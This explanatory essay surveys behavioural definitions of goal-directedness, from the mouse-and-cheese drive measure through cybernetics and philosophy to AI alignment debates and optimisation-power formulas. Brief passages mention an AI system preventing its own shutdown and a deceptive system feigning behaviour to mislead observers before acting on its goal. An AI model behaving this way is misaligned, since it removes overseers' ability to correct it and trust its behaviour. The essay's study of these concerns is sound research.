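# Defining goal-directedness by behaviour: drives, reinforcement and the comparison with alternative behaviours

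## What it means to define a goal by comparing behaviours

A system is goal-directed to the extent that its behaviour works towards some outcome. Psychologists study goal-directedness in people and animals, philosophers treat it as part of what makes something an agent, and computer scientists have begun to measure it in AI systems. Researchers can try to detect it from what a system does, or by looking for a goal in the system's internal states, such as the activity inside a neural network. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) call the first approach behavioural and the second mechanistic.

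One behavioural definition of goal-directedness compares the results of what a system does with the results of something else it could have done. If the actual behaviour produces more of some outcome than the alternative would have, the system has a drive towards that outcome, and the size of the difference is the size of the drive. Under this definition, reinforcement and punishment are changes in which behaviours the system favours over the alternatives.

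### The basic definition

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) uses a mouse looking for cheese as its running example, and a simple version illustrates the definition. A mouse stands at the centre of a corridor, with cheese at the left or right end with equal probability. The mouse smells which end the cheese is at, then walks towards it with probability 0.8 and to the other end with probability 0.2.

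The environment is everything outside the mouse that affects the result, including the corridor and the position of the cheese. The mouse's policy is the rule, possibly random, by which it chooses an action in each situation; here the rule is to follow the smell with probability 0.8. An outcome is a result that the observer decides to measure, such as whether the mouse gets the cheese. A utility function is a numerical score over outcomes that represents a candidate goal. The simplest one here is 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and 0 if it does not. The observer can use this score even if the mouse has no such number in its head.

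The expected value of a score is its average over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The cheese is on the left half the time and on the right half the time, and the mouse reaches it with probability 0.8 in either case. The expected score is therefore 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.8.

That number means little until there is something to compare it with. The comparison policy is the baseline, and a common choice is to act at random. A mouse that ignored the smell and turned left or right with equal probability would find the cheese half the time, for an expected score of 0.5. Writing π for the actual policy, π₀ for the baseline and U for the utility function, the definition is

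$$\text{drive towards } U = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[U]$$

and the mouse's drive towards the cheese is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. A drive of zero means that the mouse does no better than the baseline, and a negative drive means that it gets less of the outcome than the baseline would.

The size of the drive also depends on the units of the score, even when the mouse's behaviour stays the same. MacDermott and colleagues give the mouse +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. On that scale, the expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 for the actual policy and 0 for the random policy, so the drive is 0.6. Observers can compare two drives only if they score both on the same scale, and several of the formal measures remove the units.

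### Three choices behind the number

The observer has to make three choices before calculating anything, and each can change the answer: which outcome to measure, which alternatives to treat as open to the mouse, and which model to use to predict what those alternatives would have led to.

The drive depends on which outcome the observer measures. The mouse ends up at the left end of the corridor with probability 0.8 when the cheese is on the left and 0.2 when it is on the right, which averages to 0.5. A random mouse also ends up there half the time, so the drive towards the left end is zero. For the outcome "misses the cheese", the drive is 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3.

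Deciding how finely to describe the outcome is harder. Rajcic and Søgaard ask whether the mouse is after this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. Suppose the experimenter puts out cheddar on half the trials and brie on the rest, and the mouse treats them alike. It gets cheddar on 0.4 of all trials, against 0.25 for a random mouse, so it has a drive of 0.15 towards cheddar. It has the same drive towards brie, and a drive of 0.3 towards cheese. All three figures are correct, and the subtraction gives no reason to call one of these outcomes the mouse's real goal. A new situation can help. If the experimenter puts cheddar at one end of a corridor and brie at the other, and the mouse picks each equally often, its drive towards cheddar in that corridor is zero.

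The choice of alternatives matters just as much. In the table below, the outcome (getting the cheese) and the mouse's behaviour stay the same, and only the baseline changes.

| Baseline policy | Chance of cheese under the baseline | Drive towards the cheese |
|---|---|---|
| Turn left or right at random | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Always turn left | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Turn left, turn right or stay put, at random | 0.33 | 0.47 |
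| Stay put | 0 | 0.8 |
| Always follow the smell | 1 | −0.2 |

The last row measures how far the mouse falls short of the best policy available. Some research on AI systems uses this kind of measure. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tests a language model that moves through grids towards a goal, and reports the fraction of its actions that are optimal. Any agent that makes mistakes will fall short on such a measure, even if it does far better than chance.

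The same issue arises in work on moral responsibility. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, measure how much more likely an outcome is under the action a person took than under another action, and count negative differences as zero. In one of their examples, Bob could have shot Tom but does nothing, and Tom lives. Compared with shooting, Bob's inaction raises Tom's chance of survival from 0 to 1, but it would be strange to praise Bob for this. For praise, they therefore compare an action with a default, typically doing nothing, which makes the difference zero in Bob's case.

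The set of alternatives also determines whether inanimate objects have drives. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine replacing the mouse in the maze with a stone. The stone cannot move, so its actual and random behaviour are the same, and its drive towards the cheese is zero. A rock rolling down a hill also has zero drive if the observer accepts that it had no alternative, but if the observer treats staying at the top as an option, the rock has a drive towards the valley. This is a reason to include only alternatives that the system could really have followed, and identifying those may take experiments.

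The comparison also needs a predictive model, because an observer can see where the mouse goes but not what would have happened on the same trial if it had gone the other way. The choice of model matters if, for example, an experimenter wraps the cheese so that it gives off no smell and sprays cheese scent at the empty end. The mouse follows the scent with probability 0.8 and so gets the cheese with probability 0.2. On the experimenter's model, its drive towards the cheese is 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3. On a model in which scent marks where the cheese is, the same movements give a drive of +0.3. The experimenter's model is the right one for finding out what the mouse brings about, but the second model, though mistaken, is probably more useful for finding out what the mouse is after.

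Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner face a similar problem with a doctor who was too lazy to read a drug's warnings and honestly believes it is safe for a patient. They would judge the doctor by the probabilities that a careful reader would have had, but their definition can be used with whichever probabilities seem most appropriate. The definition in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (2019) also leaves this choice open, since it takes a set of beliefs as an input without specifying whose they are.

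The model matters most when the agent is very consistent. Imagine a mouse that always goes to the cheese it smells, so nobody sees what is at the other end on those trials. Let q be the chance that the other end holds a second, odourless piece of cheese. A random mouse would then get cheese with probability 0.5 + 0.5q, and the drive of the consistent mouse is 1 − (0.5 + 0.5q), or 0.5 × (1 − q). That is 0.5 if the other end is always empty and zero if it always holds cheese. The record of the mouse's movements and meals is identical in both cases, so the observer has to look at the other end or send another mouse there to tell them apart.

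Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that this kind of dependence is unavoidable. They hold that any measurement of agency depends on prior commitments, including where the boundary between system and environment lies and what counts as meaningfully pursuing a goal. Their argument is philosophical, and they leave a formal proof to later work. Rajcic and Søgaard go further and conclude that goal-directedness cannot be an objective measure.

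A drive of 0.3 for the mouse means nothing unless the observer states the outcome, the baseline and the model, but two observers who agree on all three will calculate the same number. The choice of outcome and baseline depends on what the observer wants to know, whereas the model makes predictions about the corridor that can be wrong.

### Whether, which and how strongly

People who discuss goals often confuse three questions: whether a system has a goal, which goal it has, and how strongly or how well it pursues that goal. Identifying a system's drive does not answer all three.

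The definition gives a number for each outcome rather than a yes-or-no answer to whether a system has a goal. Almost any regular behaviour produces a positive number for some outcome. A mouse that always turned left, whatever it smelled, would have a drive of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 towards the left end of the corridor. That is larger than the cheese-seeking mouse's drive of 0.3 towards the cheese, although most people would say the left-turning mouse was acting out of habit. A yes-or-no answer requires a further test, such as whether the behaviour changes when the cheese moves.

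Inverse reinforcement learning is the main approach to working out which goal a system has. Its methods infer the reward or utility function that would explain the system's behaviour. MacDermott and colleagues distinguish this from their own question, which is to what extent a system is optimising a goal. The cheddar and brie example shows that answering one question does not settle the other, because the observer can calculate the drive towards each candidate goal exactly and still not know which candidate to prefer.

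Strength and ability are also easy to confuse. Consider two mice that both reach the cheese with probability 0.8. The first has a perfect nose but wanders off in the wrong direction a fifth of the time. The second always follows its nose, but its nose is right only four times in five. Each has a drive of 0.3. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes these cases because it defines goal-directedness as a propensity to use the resources and capabilities one has. It divides the basic difference by the difference that full use of the agent's capabilities would make. The first mouse could have reached the cheese with probability 1, so it scores 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6. The second could not have done better than 0.8, so it scores 0.3 / 0.3 = 1.

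### Why leave the inside out

A definition that refers only to behaviour can apply to a mouse, a thermostat and a language model, which have little in common internally. It also does not require deciding first whether they have minds. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that ascribing mental states such as goals to a system is justified when it helps predict what the system will do, and MacDermott and colleagues build their measure on this idea.

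Another reason to define goals by behaviour is that many questions about goals are about consequences. Two systems that would act identically in every possible situation would have the same effects on the world, even if one deliberates and the other looks up its actions in an enormous table. Someone who cares only about those effects has no reason to assign them different goals. A behavioural definition is also practical because the insides of a modern AI system are hard to read. Rajcic and Søgaard describe the billions of weights in a language model as unfathomable to the engineer.

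Although a drive is defined without reference to the system's internals, an observer can use any evidence, including internal evidence, to estimate how large the drive is. A policy covers everything the system would do, including in situations nobody has observed, so an observer's record of behaviour is always incomplete. Examining a brain or a program may be the best way to predict the rest.

### The word "drive" and related proposals

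In psychology, "drive" has usually meant something internal. According to Young and Brown's encyclopedia article *Drives*, Robert Woodworth introduced the term to American psychology in 1918, taking it from mechanics, where a machine's drive is the energy that makes it go. Clark Hull later used it for a general energising factor that strengthens whatever habits are active. The internal sense is still in use. In the theory that *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reviews, a drive is a function of the body's internal state, and an outcome is rewarding to the extent that it reduces the drive. A starving mouse in an empty box has a strong drive in this sense, but its drive towards food is zero in the comparative sense, because no policy available to it produces any food.

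Carl Warden came closer to a behavioural definition of drive. Young and Brown report that he defined it as persisting goal-oriented behaviour and measured its strength by how often a rat crossed an electrified grille to reach food, water or a mate.

The comparative definition has no single founding text, and the difference it is based on has no standard name. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner write their version as δ. Everitt and colleagues use it as the numerator of a fraction, with a baseline that picks actions uniformly at random. Other proposals compare probabilities instead of results. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, describe more and less goal-directed ways of generating policies, and calculate how much more likely the observed policy is under the more goal-directed ones. MacDermott and colleagues measure how much better a goal predicts an agent's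 actions than chance does, so a mouse that reliably avoids the cheese can score as highly as one that reliably finds it. They point out that the cheese-avoiding mouse would get a negative score if their measure were multiplied by the sign of the basic difference (actual expected utility minus random expected utility).

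## Conceptual arguments for and against defining goals by behaviour

Formal measures of goal-directedness are recent, but scientists and philosophers have tried to define goals by behaviour since at least the 1940s. During the Second World War, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow tried to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. According to Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, this work led to one early attempt, a short essay they wrote with Arturo Rosenblueth. The essay became central to the founding of cybernetics, the study of feedback and control in animals and machines.

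### Purpose and feedback

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, proposed to study an object by how it and its surroundings affect each other, leaving out its internal structure. They called behaviour purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a goal, meaning a final condition in which the object reaches a definite relation, in space or time, to some other object or event. A torpedo that seeks its target has purposeful behaviour. A clock does not have purposeful behaviour, even though its designer had a purpose, because its orderly movement has no final condition. A gun does not have it either, because someone can fire it at random as easily as at a target.

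Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow admitted that their definition of purposeful behaviour was vague, but they defended the concept by arguing that the purpose of a voluntary action is a physiological fact. In their example, a person who decides to drink selects the goal of bringing the glass to the mouth, and the muscle movements follow automatically. This defence relies on what happens inside the person, which is odd for a method that ignores internal structure.

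Their account of feedback is more precise. In negative feedback, the gap between a system's present state and its goal controls what the system does next. A torpedo that detects its target to the left turns left, and stops turning once the target is straight ahead. The current error guides each movement, so this account avoids the once-standard complaint that talk of purpose in science requires the future to act on the present.

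Rosenblueth and colleagues also distinguished behaviour that involves prediction from behaviour that does not. An amoeba follows the source it reacts to, whereas a cat chasing a mouse runs towards where the mouse will be. An observer can detect this prediction by watching where the cat runs. Throwing a stone at a moving target requires two predictions, one for the target and one for the stone.

### Plasticity and persistence

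In the following two decades, Gerd Sommerhoff, Richard Braithwaite and Ernest Nagel developed more careful versions of the idea. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, describes two features these accounts rely on. A system is plastic with respect to an outcome if it reaches that outcome from different starting positions or by different routes. It is persistent if it compensates for disturbances that would otherwise prevent the outcome. A falcon is plastic with respect to catching prey because it heads for the prey from anywhere in a field, and persistent because it changes course when the prey moves.

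Persistence already involves a comparison with an alternative behaviour. A disturbance is something that would have stopped the falcon if the falcon had not adjusted, so the baseline is a falcon that keeps flying straight. A drive involves the same kind of comparison, but the observer chooses the baseline.

On these accounts, a system's goal does not depend on how the system came about. Tugby reports Rosenblueth and Wiener's 1950 example of a weapon that turns out to be organised so as to kill innocent people, contrary to its designer's intentions. The weapon's goal would then differ from the designer's. Theories that define an artefact's goal by its designer's intentions cannot allow this, and they also explain one kind of purpose by appealing to another.

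*Goal Attributions in Biology* (Okasha, 2022) describes and rejects a further argument by Nagel for defining goals by behaviour. The biologist Ernst Mayr held that a process is goal-directed if an evolved program guides it. Nagel objected that nobody can observe such a program, yet people judge reliably which processes are goal-directed, so he sought a definition based on what people can observe. Okasha replies that Nagel confused how we can tell that something is goal-directed with what makes it so. For instance, people can recognise gold by its colour and weight, even though its atoms make it gold.

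### Marbles, pendulums and thermostats

A marble in a bowl is a problem for any account of goal-directedness based only on plasticity and persistence, because the marble reaches the bottom from any starting point and returns there after a push. Bedau (1992) argues in *Goal-directed systems and the good* that many systems that settle into an equilibrium have both properties, although hardly anyone would call them goal-directed. Nagel agreed that the concept had to exclude these cases, because it would be useless if it covered nearly every physical process.

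Nagel therefore added a third requirement, that independent variables govern the system. He did not make it entirely clear which variables he meant, so Bedau tries six versions of the requirement. For comparison, Bedau uses the system that keeps mammals' blood at about 90% water, which everyone in the debate accepts as goal-directed. The kidneys remove water from the blood, and the muscles release water into it.

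| Added requirement | Bedau's counterexample |
|---|---|
| At least two independent variables govern the system | A pendulum on a rubber band passes, because temperature changes its length |
| At least two independent forces restore the goal state | A steel pendulum above a magnet passes, because gravity and magnetism both pull it back |
| The restoring forces are independent but coordinated | The kidneys and muscles fail, because each responds only to the water in the blood |
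| The disturbing forces are independent of the restoring forces | Most genuine goal-directed systems fail, because they balance one against the other |
| Those forces are independent except for the balance that the system itself creates | The marble passes, because the balance disappears if someone breaks the bowl |
| The causal link between disturbance and correction is not simple and direct | A sufficiently elaborate pendulum passes, such as one whose length varies with traffic on the Golden Gate Bridge |

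Bedau concludes that the marble's behaviour is not goal-directed because it is of no value to anything, not because it is too simple. If an animal used a marble and bowl inside its body as an organ of balance, the marble would move exactly as before, but it would now be part of a goal-directed system. If this is right, behaviour alone does not determine whether a system has a goal. One difficulty for Bedau's proposal is that someone bent on revenge has a goal even if achieving it would ruin everyone involved and benefit nobody.

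The comparative definition gives the marble in the bowl a drive of zero if the observer accepts that it had no alternative, like a rock rolling down a hill. But physics governs thermostats too, so there has to be a reason to say that a thermostat has alternatives and a marble does not. One possible reason is that the laws of nature allow someone to wire the same thermostat in reverse, so that it heats a room that is already warm. Nagel made a similar point about the governor of a steam engine, a pair of spinning arms that regulates the engine's speed. Until someone connects the governor to the engine, any position of the arms is compatible with any speed. But someone could also flatten the bowl, and then the marble would stay wherever a push left it. The observer still has to decide which changes count as alternative behaviours of the same system and which produce a different system.

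A thermostat passes the tests of plasticity and persistence, and the cybernetic theorists called it goal-directed, but its goal is less obvious. If someone puts a lamp next to its sensor, the thermostat will switch off the heating and let the room go cold. It therefore controls the temperature at the sensor, and controls the room's temperature only as long as the two match. Okasha discusses a similar example from the philosopher Larry Wright, in which plankton move up and down in the water each day. Wright thought they did this to keep the light around them constant, which experimenters can check with artificial lights, and that the benefit was a steady supply of oxygen. Okasha thinks the benefit is more likely to be something like avoiding predators. In both cases, an experiment can separate outcomes that normally occur together.

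### Goals that a system never reaches

A system can also have a goal and fail to reach it. Rosenblueth and colleagues described a machine that chases a moving light. If it overshoots badly, it receives an even stronger signal to turn back, overshoots further on the other side, and misses the light in widening swings. They compared it to patients with damage to the cerebellum, whose hands swing more and more as they bring a glass of water to their lips, until the water spills.

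According to Tugby, the philosopher Israel Scheffler saw that failures to reach a goal were a serious problem for behavioural accounts. If having a goal means reaching an outcome from many starting points, it is hard to distinguish a system that always fails from one that has no goal. Scheffler's example was a cat crouching in front of a mousehole from which nothing comes out. The cat is presumably after a mouse, but its crouching is equally consistent with waiting for a bird. Okasha adds the case of a salmon swimming home to a stream that has dried up. The salmon's goal no longer exists, so its behaviour has no final state to reach.

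The usual fix is to define a system's goal by what it would have done in other circumstances. On this view, the cat's goal is to catch a mouse if it would have chased and caught one that appeared. Tugby shows that this definition faces the same difficulties philosophers met when they tried to define properties such as fragility by what would happen if someone struck the object.

One difficulty is that the new circumstances may change the goal. Suppose the cat's owner would have offered it salmon when the mouse appeared. The cat would then have lost interest in the mouse, so the test gives the wrong answer about what it was waiting for. A defender can require that the cat's relevant psychological and physical properties stay the same for long enough. This requirement does not help with a bird of prey that tries to kill but always strikes slightly off target and only wounds. Nothing inside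 the bird changes, and in every circumstance it behaves as if wounding were its goal.

The test can also count too many things as goals. As Scheffler pointed out, the cat would have gone after a bowl of cream if one had appeared, but this does not mean that it was crouching at the hole to get cream.

Another attempted fix is to say that the system would reach its goal if there were no obstacles. But nobody can list every possible obstacle in advance. If an obstacle is anything that prevents the outcome, the claim is only that the outcome would happen unless something prevented it, which is true of any outcome. Tugby does not claim to have shown that every version must fail, but he suggests that goal-directedness may be a real property of a system that explains what it would do in other circumstances, and that those facts about its behaviour may be only symptoms of the property.

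Some of these cases are more serious problems for the comparative definition than others. The owner with the salmon is a minor problem, because a drive is an average over situations. Suppose the cat catches 60% of the mice that appear when it is not interrupted, the owner interrupts a tenth of the time, and a cat acting at random would catch none. The cat's drive towards catching mice only falls from 0.6 to 0.54. But averaging requires the observer to specify which situations to include and how common each one is.

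The cream example shows that a drive describes a whole policy and may not explain a particular action. The cat does have drives towards both mice and cream. To find out why it is crouching at the hole, the observer needs a narrower comparison, such as whether it would still crouch there without the smell of mice. If it would leave, the crouching depends on mice in a way that it does not depend on cream.

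The bird is the hardest case for the behavioural definition. An observer could check whether it keeps attacking wounded prey or loses interest. But if no situation would ever reveal a preference for killing, a defender of the definition has to say that there is no further fact about the bird's goal. Critics find that implausible because they think the bird could still intend to kill.

Okasha would rather stop defining goals by behaviour and look for an inner state that represents the goal, though not necessarily a conscious one. The salmon could represent its stream even after the stream has dried up. He concedes that it is unclear whether this covers every process biologists regard as goal-directed, such as a tadpole's development into a frog. Tugby doubts that simple goal-directed systems literally contain representations at all.

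### The intentional stance

Dennett offers another way to handle these cases. In his view, a system has a goal if crediting it with one helps to predict what it will do. He called this way of predicting the intentional stance. Someone who takes this stance treats the system as a rational agent, credits it with the beliefs and desires it ought to have in its situation, and predicts that it will act rationally on them.

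The stance explains failure better, because it attributes beliefs as well as desires to systems. If we assume that the cat wants a mouse and believes there is one in the hole, we can predict that it will keep still and watch the hole, even if the hole is empty. Likewise, the salmon can be described as swimming towards a stream that it wrongly believes exists. Attributing beliefs and desires to the marble adds nothing, because we can already use gravity to predict where it will go.

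Dennett also denied that there is a sharp line between really having a goal and behaving as if one had it. Okasha thinks Dennett may well be right. He points out that if a system differed from a genuine agent in a way that never affected its behaviour, no experiment could detect the difference.

But predictions based on goals can work for the wrong reason. Okasha describes *Portia* spiders, which make long detours around obstacles to reach their prey, even when the detour takes the prey out of sight. Experiments showed that the spiders use a simple rule based on the horizontal lines in their field of view, although they seem to scan the ground first and plan a route. Assuming that the spider has a plan predicts its route well enough in ordinary conditions, but someone who knows the rule can also predict when the spider will go wrong, for instance if an experimenter puts misleading lines in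 its way.

Whether a goal helps to predict a system depends on what else the observer knows. *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* (Shah, 2018) gives the example of evolution. Before people understood natural selection, they explained the complexity of nature by an intelligent designer. The theory of natural selection then allowed much more detailed predictions, and the designer no longer seemed necessary. Calling something goal-directed may partly mean that we have no better model of it. This fits Rajcic and Søgaard's view that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. However, formal versions of the intentional stance reduce the problem by specifying which other predictions the goal-based ones have to beat.

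The AI researcher Richard Ngo argues that the intentional stance works well for cats because people already know roughly what cats want, but that nobody has comparable knowledge of the goals a neural network with a trillion parameters is likely to have.

### Shah's two tic-tac-toe players

Shah and Ngo work on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. Alignment researchers care about how goal-directedness is defined because they want to predict what an advanced system would do in untested circumstances. Shah's example is a system that prevents people from switching it off because it could not achieve its goal once switched off.

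Shah compares two programs that play tic-tac-toe. One reads the rules and searches through possible continuations for the best move. The other looks up its move in a table that covers every position. They play identically, but only the searching program seems to be trying to win. If the rules change so that getting three in a row loses, the searching program reads the new rules and still plays perfectly, while the other keeps completing rows and loses to almost anyone. Shah concludes that when people credit an agent with a goal, they are predicting how it will behave in new circumstances.

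The comparative definition can distinguish the two programs if it takes both games into account. Suppose there are no draws, each program wins 90% of ordinary games against a weak opponent, and a program that moves at random wins half its games under either set of rules. Both programs then have a drive of 0.4 towards winning the ordinary game. If the searching program also wins 90% of reversed games and the table wins only 10%, their average win rates over an equal mixture of the two games are 90% and 50%. The searching program's drive towards winning is then still 0.4, while the table's is zero.

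Someone could add the reversed game and any other variant they thought of to the table. A table covering every possible variant would always behave like the searching program, so the two would be equally goal-directed on a behavioural definition. One commenter on Shah's post suggested that the goal-directed behaviour lies in the creation of the table. Shah agreed that some goal must have guided the choice of those moves from all the possible ones, but said the goal need not be inside the program.

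Looking for search inside a program does not solve the problem either. Shah mentions an agent that searches its possible actions for ones that begin with the letter A. It optimises for a criterion, but it does not seem to have a goal in the relevant sense. Shah also excludes goals such as "follow this particular policy", because otherwise the lookup table would count as pursuing one. He says he does not know how to draw this line in theory.

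### Shimi, Ngo and their critics

In 2020, Adam Shimi defended a purely behavioural definition of goal-directedness. He argued that alignment researchers want to know whether goal-directed systems are safe and competitive with other systems, and that both properties depend only on what a system does. If goal-directedness depended on anything else, two systems could be equally safe and competitive but differ in how goal-directed they were. As with the definition of drive, researchers could still use a system's internals as evidence.

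Ngo replied that a property can help to predict behaviour without being a property of behaviour. Knowing that people are angry helps to predict whether they are safe to be around, but one of two equally angry people may be too tired to start a fight. A behavioural definition of anger would also struggle to separate real anger from pretence. Another critic argued that goals cause behaviour, so it makes little sense to define them by it. The critic also thought that human goals were the more important ones to understand, since alignment is about building AI that does what people want.

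Shimi conceded that his argument from safety and competitiveness probably failed, but he still held that two systems with the same behaviour in every possible situation should count as equally goal-directed. Ngo thought that this case was too remote to matter. He saw no way for a system to match a generally intelligent one in every situation without doing basically the same thinking, unless it was an infinite lookup table. He compared Shimi's argument to telling a rocket engineer that the concept of length has to work for parts moving at the speed of light.

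Ngo's main argument for looking at cognition is that real agents have limited rationality, so they can be trying to achieve something without choosing the best way to do it. A chess player who loses every game could be a weak player trying to win or a strong player trying to lose, so an observer can't infer the goal from the results without knowing something about the player's abilities. Ngo therefore describes goal-directedness as a set of abilities, including making plans, comparing them by their outcomes and adapting them as circumstances change.

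The chess example is a weaker objection if the observer can create new situations. If someone points out an available checkmate in one move, the weak player takes it and the strong one does not. Everitt and colleagues' measure similarly judges an agent against what it could have achieved by fully using its capabilities. These tests help only if the agent's limitations vary between situations. Mathematical results on inferring goals from behaviour show how much can remain undetermined when the observer knows nothing about those limitations.

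Ngo's example of the Go program AlphaGo makes a stronger case for looking at how a system works inside. The full program searches through many possible games before it moves. One of its components, a neural network that evaluates positions, can play very well without any search. It would be hard to tell from their games that the two work differently, but knowing this helps predict how they will play in positions nobody has seen.

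Shimi (2021), in *Goal-Directedness and Behavior, Redux*, called his earlier ideas confused and set out a more modest position. He denied being a behaviourist, since he follows Dennett in crediting systems with beliefs and desires, and said that checking whether a system is goal-directed probably requires knowledge of its structure in practice. He still held that researchers need a clearer idea of the range of behaviours that goal-directed systems can show. He argued that even someone who defines goal-directedness by internal structure has to choose a structure that produces the right behaviour. He acknowledged that describing the range of goal-directed behaviours formally might be impossible.

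*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* (Xu, 2021) gives an internal definition, on which an agent is goal-directed if its mechanism divides into a goal and a process that optimises for it. Xu conjectures that an agent that reliably achieves complicated goals in varied environments will have such a mechanism, which would make the internal and behavioural definitions agree in the cases that matter most. Xu also notes that different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour, as when one program solves mazes with rules of thumb and another by systematic search. Shimi commented that these two programs would behave alike only on the mazes that someone had tested, and that the rules of thumb would fail in some other maze.

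Much of the disagreement comes from using "behaviour" for both a system's record so far and its whole policy. Shah's tic-tac-toe players and Xu's maze solvers show that the record is not enough to define a goal, but they do not show this about the policy, because in each case the two systems would act differently in some situation. But nobody can observe a whole policy, so a definition based on it can't be applied just by watching the system, which was the advantage Nagel wanted. The undated wiki page *Behavior versus structure* argues that internal evidence is still useful because a system's structure determines all the ways it could act, and which inputs would lead it to do something dangerous. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* (2026) proposes intervening on a system to test whether it has a mechanism that stores a goal or only appears to have a goal.

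The gap between record and policy matters most when a system is deceptive. A commenter on Shimi's later post pointed out that a goal-directed system could temporarily adopt almost any behaviour to mislead people. Shimi replied that the system would eventually have to act on its goal to achieve it, but he was not sure that anyone could detect the deception before then. A definition that covers the whole policy includes what the system does after it stops pretending, so it identifies the goal correctly, but someone who has seen only the pretence would still get the goal wrong.

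## Measures that compare an agent's results with those of alternative policies

The basic drive is hard to compare across agents and tasks. The mouse's drive of 0.3 towards the cheese depends on how the observer scores the cheese. It also does not show how hard the gain was to achieve, or whether the mouse could have done better. Several researchers have proposed measures that keep the comparison with alternative policies but replace the subtraction.

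### Counting the alternatives that do as well

Optimisation power measures how small a target an agent hits. In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky assumes that the observer knows how the agent ranks the possible outcomes and has some way of counting them. The observer finds the share of outcomes that rank at least as high as the one that occurred, and takes a logarithm:

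$$\text{optimisation power} = \log_2 \frac{\text{number of possible outcomes}}{\text{number ranked at least as high as the actual one}}$$

The result is in bits, and each halving of the share adds one bit. An outcome in the top millionth gets about 20 bits. Only the ranking of outcomes matters, so the units of the score don't affect the result. A mouse that gets the cheese has reached the better of two outcomes and gets 1 bit, while a mouse that misses it gets 0.

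This is a score for a single result. Yudkowsky suggests that someone who knows the utility function and the likely consequences of each plan could score a plan in the same way, by how improbably high its expected utility is among all possible plans. Kosoy and Appel (2021), in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, define a measure of this kind for policies. They call it physicalist intelligence, because it belongs to a theory of agents that reason about themselves as part of the physical world. Their version uses a loss, which the agent tries to keep low. In terms of utility, and for a setting as simple as the mouse's, it comes to

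$$g = -\log_2 \Pr_{\pi' \sim \xi}\big[\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[U] \ge \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U]\,\big]$$

where π is the actual policy and ξ is the distribution from which the observer draws alternative policies π′. The score is high if a randomly drawn policy would rarely do as well as the actual one.

The mouse smells cheese on the left or the right and can turn either way in each case, so it has four deterministic policies: following the smell, going against it, always turning left and always turning right. These find the cheese with probability 1, 0, 0.5 and 0.5, respectively. If the observer draws each policy equally often, only following the smell does at least as well as the actual mouse, which succeeds with probability 0.8. The actual mouse therefore scores −log₂(1/4), or 2 bits. A mouse that follows the smell always, or only 51% of the time, also scores 2 bits, because no policy in the set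 has a success probability between 0.5 and 1.

The measure becomes finer when there are more policies to count. Suppose the mouse visits ten corridors of different colours, which gives 20 equally common situations and 2²⁰ deterministic policies. A perfect mouse scores 20 bits. A mouse that always goes wrong in one particular situation scores 15.6 bits, because 21 policies do at least as well. The perfect mouse's drive is 0.5 whether there is one corridor or ten, so the extra bits reflect how many separate choices it has to get right.

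The observer could also stay with one corridor and include random policies. If the probability of following the smell is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 for each side, 8% of policies do at least as well as the actual mouse, so the mouse scores 3.6 bits. A mouse that succeeds with probability 0.9 scores 5.6 bits. A mouse that always succeeds has an infinite score, because the probability of drawing a policy that does as well is zero.

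### Simple policies and contrived goals

Counting every possibility equally can give a huge score to a trivial achievement. In the comments on *Measuring Optimization Power*, one reader compared two tasks that each require ten million bits of output. The first requires all the bits to be the same, and the second requires them to form an audio file of a nice-sounding song. Only two outputs solve the first task, so a solution scores 9,999,999 bits. Many more files contain nice songs, so a song scores less, although it seems much harder to produce. Yudkowsky replied that repeating a bit only seems easy because people can immediately see a short program that does it. Someone who tried outputs at random would find repeating a bit harder than producing a song.

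Kosoy and Appel's measure can take this into account, because they suggest drawing alternative policies from a distribution that favours simple ones. A standard choice gives each policy a weight of about 2⁻ᴷ, where K is its Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. If a 100-bit program can repeat a bit ten million times, a randomly drawn policy will do so with a probability of at least about 2⁻¹⁰⁰, so the score is at most about 100 bits.

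A different problem arises when the agent's goal is unknown. Suppose someone flips a coin 30 times. A mind that wanted the exact sequence that came up would have 30 bits of optimisation power, but the flips are no evidence that such a mind exists. Yudkowsky answers that positing a goal only makes sense if describing the goal and the agent's power shortens the description of what happens. Here it does not, because stating the goal takes as many bits as listing the flips.

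Kosoy (2023), in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, builds a similar penalty into a measure that does not need a goal as an input. She had earlier proposed a related measure under the name goal-directed intelligence. The formula for the 2023 version, which Xu and Rivera give in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, amounts to

$$g(\pi) = \sup_{u,M}\big[\,L_{u,M}(\pi) - K(u,M)\,\big]$$

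Here u is a candidate utility function, and M is in effect a programming language. L is the length in bits of the simplest policy that gets at least as much expected utility as the actual one. This expected utility is averaged over environments, with more weight on those that have short programs in M. The score is the largest value of L minus K(u,M) for any pair of u and M, where K(u,M) is the number of bits needed to describe the pair.

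A utility function contrived to reward exactly the actual policy takes about as many bits to describe as the policy itself, so it yields a score near zero. A strong chess program could score much higher, because the rules of chess are short but every program that plays equally well might be long.

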